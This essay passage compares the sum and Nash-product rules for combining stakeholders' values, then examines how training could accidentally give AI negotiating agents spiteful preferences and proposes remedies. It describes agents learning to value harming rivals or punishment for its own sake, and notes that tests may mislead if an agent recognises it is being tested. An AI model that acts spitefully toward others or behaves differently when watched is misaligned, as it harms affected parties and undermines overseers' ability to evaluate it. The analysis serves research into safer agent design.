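There seems to be no public evidence that any deployed system uses a formal bargaining rule to combine stakeholders' values. The deployed methods that Halpern and colleagues describe work like elections. But developers could adopt the Nash product because ordinary people seem to like its results.

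In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked American adults to imagine a health department choosing among three proposals that affected three equally large groups, and to pick the best compromise. In one scenario, one proposal would save the groups $1, $101 and $101 per medical visit, and another would save each group $51. The unequal proposal has the larger sum (203 to 153), but the equal one has the larger product (132,651 to 10,201). The third proposal was worse on both measures.

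In the main set of scenarios where the two rules disagreed, participants who saw only the numbers chose the product's proposal 54% of the time and the sum's 17%. Random guessing would have given each 33%. Participants who also saw charts chose the product's proposal 67% to 76% of the time, even when the chart was designed to make the sum easy to see. Dislike of inequality doesn't seem to fully explain the result, since participants also preferred the product to a version of the sum that penalized inequality.

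Moore and colleagues also found that the two rules disagreed in about 15% of the cases in one large dataset of moral dilemmas, but in only about 1% or fewer in two others. The answers of GPT-4, the best language model they tested, favoured the product even more strongly than people's did.

But every outcome in the experiment was a benefit, and no group cared about what the others got, so the participants were not endorsing a rule that counts spite. To see how they might have judged such a rule, suppose one proposal gives each group 51 units, and another gives one group 81 and the others 31 each. Without spite, both rules pick the equal proposal. If the favoured group loses 0.3 units of satisfaction for every unit that either of the others gets, its score falls to about 20 under the equal proposal and 62 under the unequal one, and both rules switch to the unequal one.

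Choosing the product for its popular appeal would also rule out a possible defence, rescaling each person's utilities. Rescaling removed Bob's advantage under the sum in some cases, but it never changes which outcome maximises the product.

### AI agents bargaining for people

A person who isn't spiteful may still end up with a spiteful AI agent negotiating for her. In the earlier cases, Bob hired a spiteful agent on purpose, but *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* describes four ways in which training could produce spite by accident.

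Competition is the most direct way training could produce spite. Suppose an agent can give up one point to take three from its rival. It should decline if developers judge it by its own score, but accept if they keep whichever agent finishes first, in which case a preference for hurting rivals will help it win. With only two agents, this resembles training for a spite weight of 1, which means valuing a rival's loss as much as an equal gain of its own.

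Training may also favour spite because it is useful as a commitment. According to the essay, this is more likely in environments where one side's aggression makes the other back down, as in Chicken or Heifetz and colleagues' example of competing firms.

A third source is imitation. People often retaliate even when it does them no good, and negotiators tend to overestimate how much of one side's gain is the other's loss. An agent that learns from human behaviour could pick up both habits.

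Finally, an agent may learn a reasonable policy and apply it badly. Suppose agents learn to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. If no agent betrays another during training, the punishment never happens, so training doesn't correct its harshness. An agent might also learn to value punishment for its own sake, because this is simpler than working out when punishment will deter.

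The essay suggests that developers could judge agents by their own scores instead of their rank, reward them for benefiting others, use fewer zero-sum games, and remove vindictive examples from the training data. They could also search for situations that provoke an agent into conflict and penalise spiteful responses. Like the four explanations, these remedies are theoretical, and the essay reports no experiments. According to the essay, it is also uncertain whether developers could influence the preferences of an AI whose training had otherwise gone wrong.

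A less spiteful agent might also get worse offers, just as Bob does when he has no spite. According to the essay, this effect is probably small, because other agents may not know what the agent's developers did or may have already committed to their demands. This also implies that making an agent less spiteful won't do much to calm its opponents.

It would be hard to test an agent for spite, because people usually want their representatives to punish cheating sometimes. Unlike with Bob, developers can at least put the same agent in the same situation many times, changing only whether the punishment could deter anyone. But the test will be less informative if the agent can tell it is being tested.

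Experiments on language-model bargainers address only part of this problem. The surrogate-goal experiments by Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested how agents respond to threats, not whether they enjoy carrying them out. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) has agents haggle in nine simulated markets, each for a different consumer product, and uses human preferences to help evaluate them. Its emphasis on fairness and trust could discourage ruthless agents. But when a buyer and seller in such a market fail to agree, there is usually just no sale, so success at haggling is weak evidence of how an agent would behave if it could destroy the other side's property.

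*A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) covers negotiations among more than two parties and calculates which outcomes would maximise the sum and the product of their payoffs. For the product, it uses logarithms, which require positive payoffs, so it sets the minimum payoff slightly above zero. This is harmless if payoffs measure only what each party gets for itself. If they included spite, the minimum would give Bob a veto. With a spite weight of 1, his payoff is positive only when he gets more than half, so a planner who applied the minimum would always have to give him more than half, even when maximising the sum.
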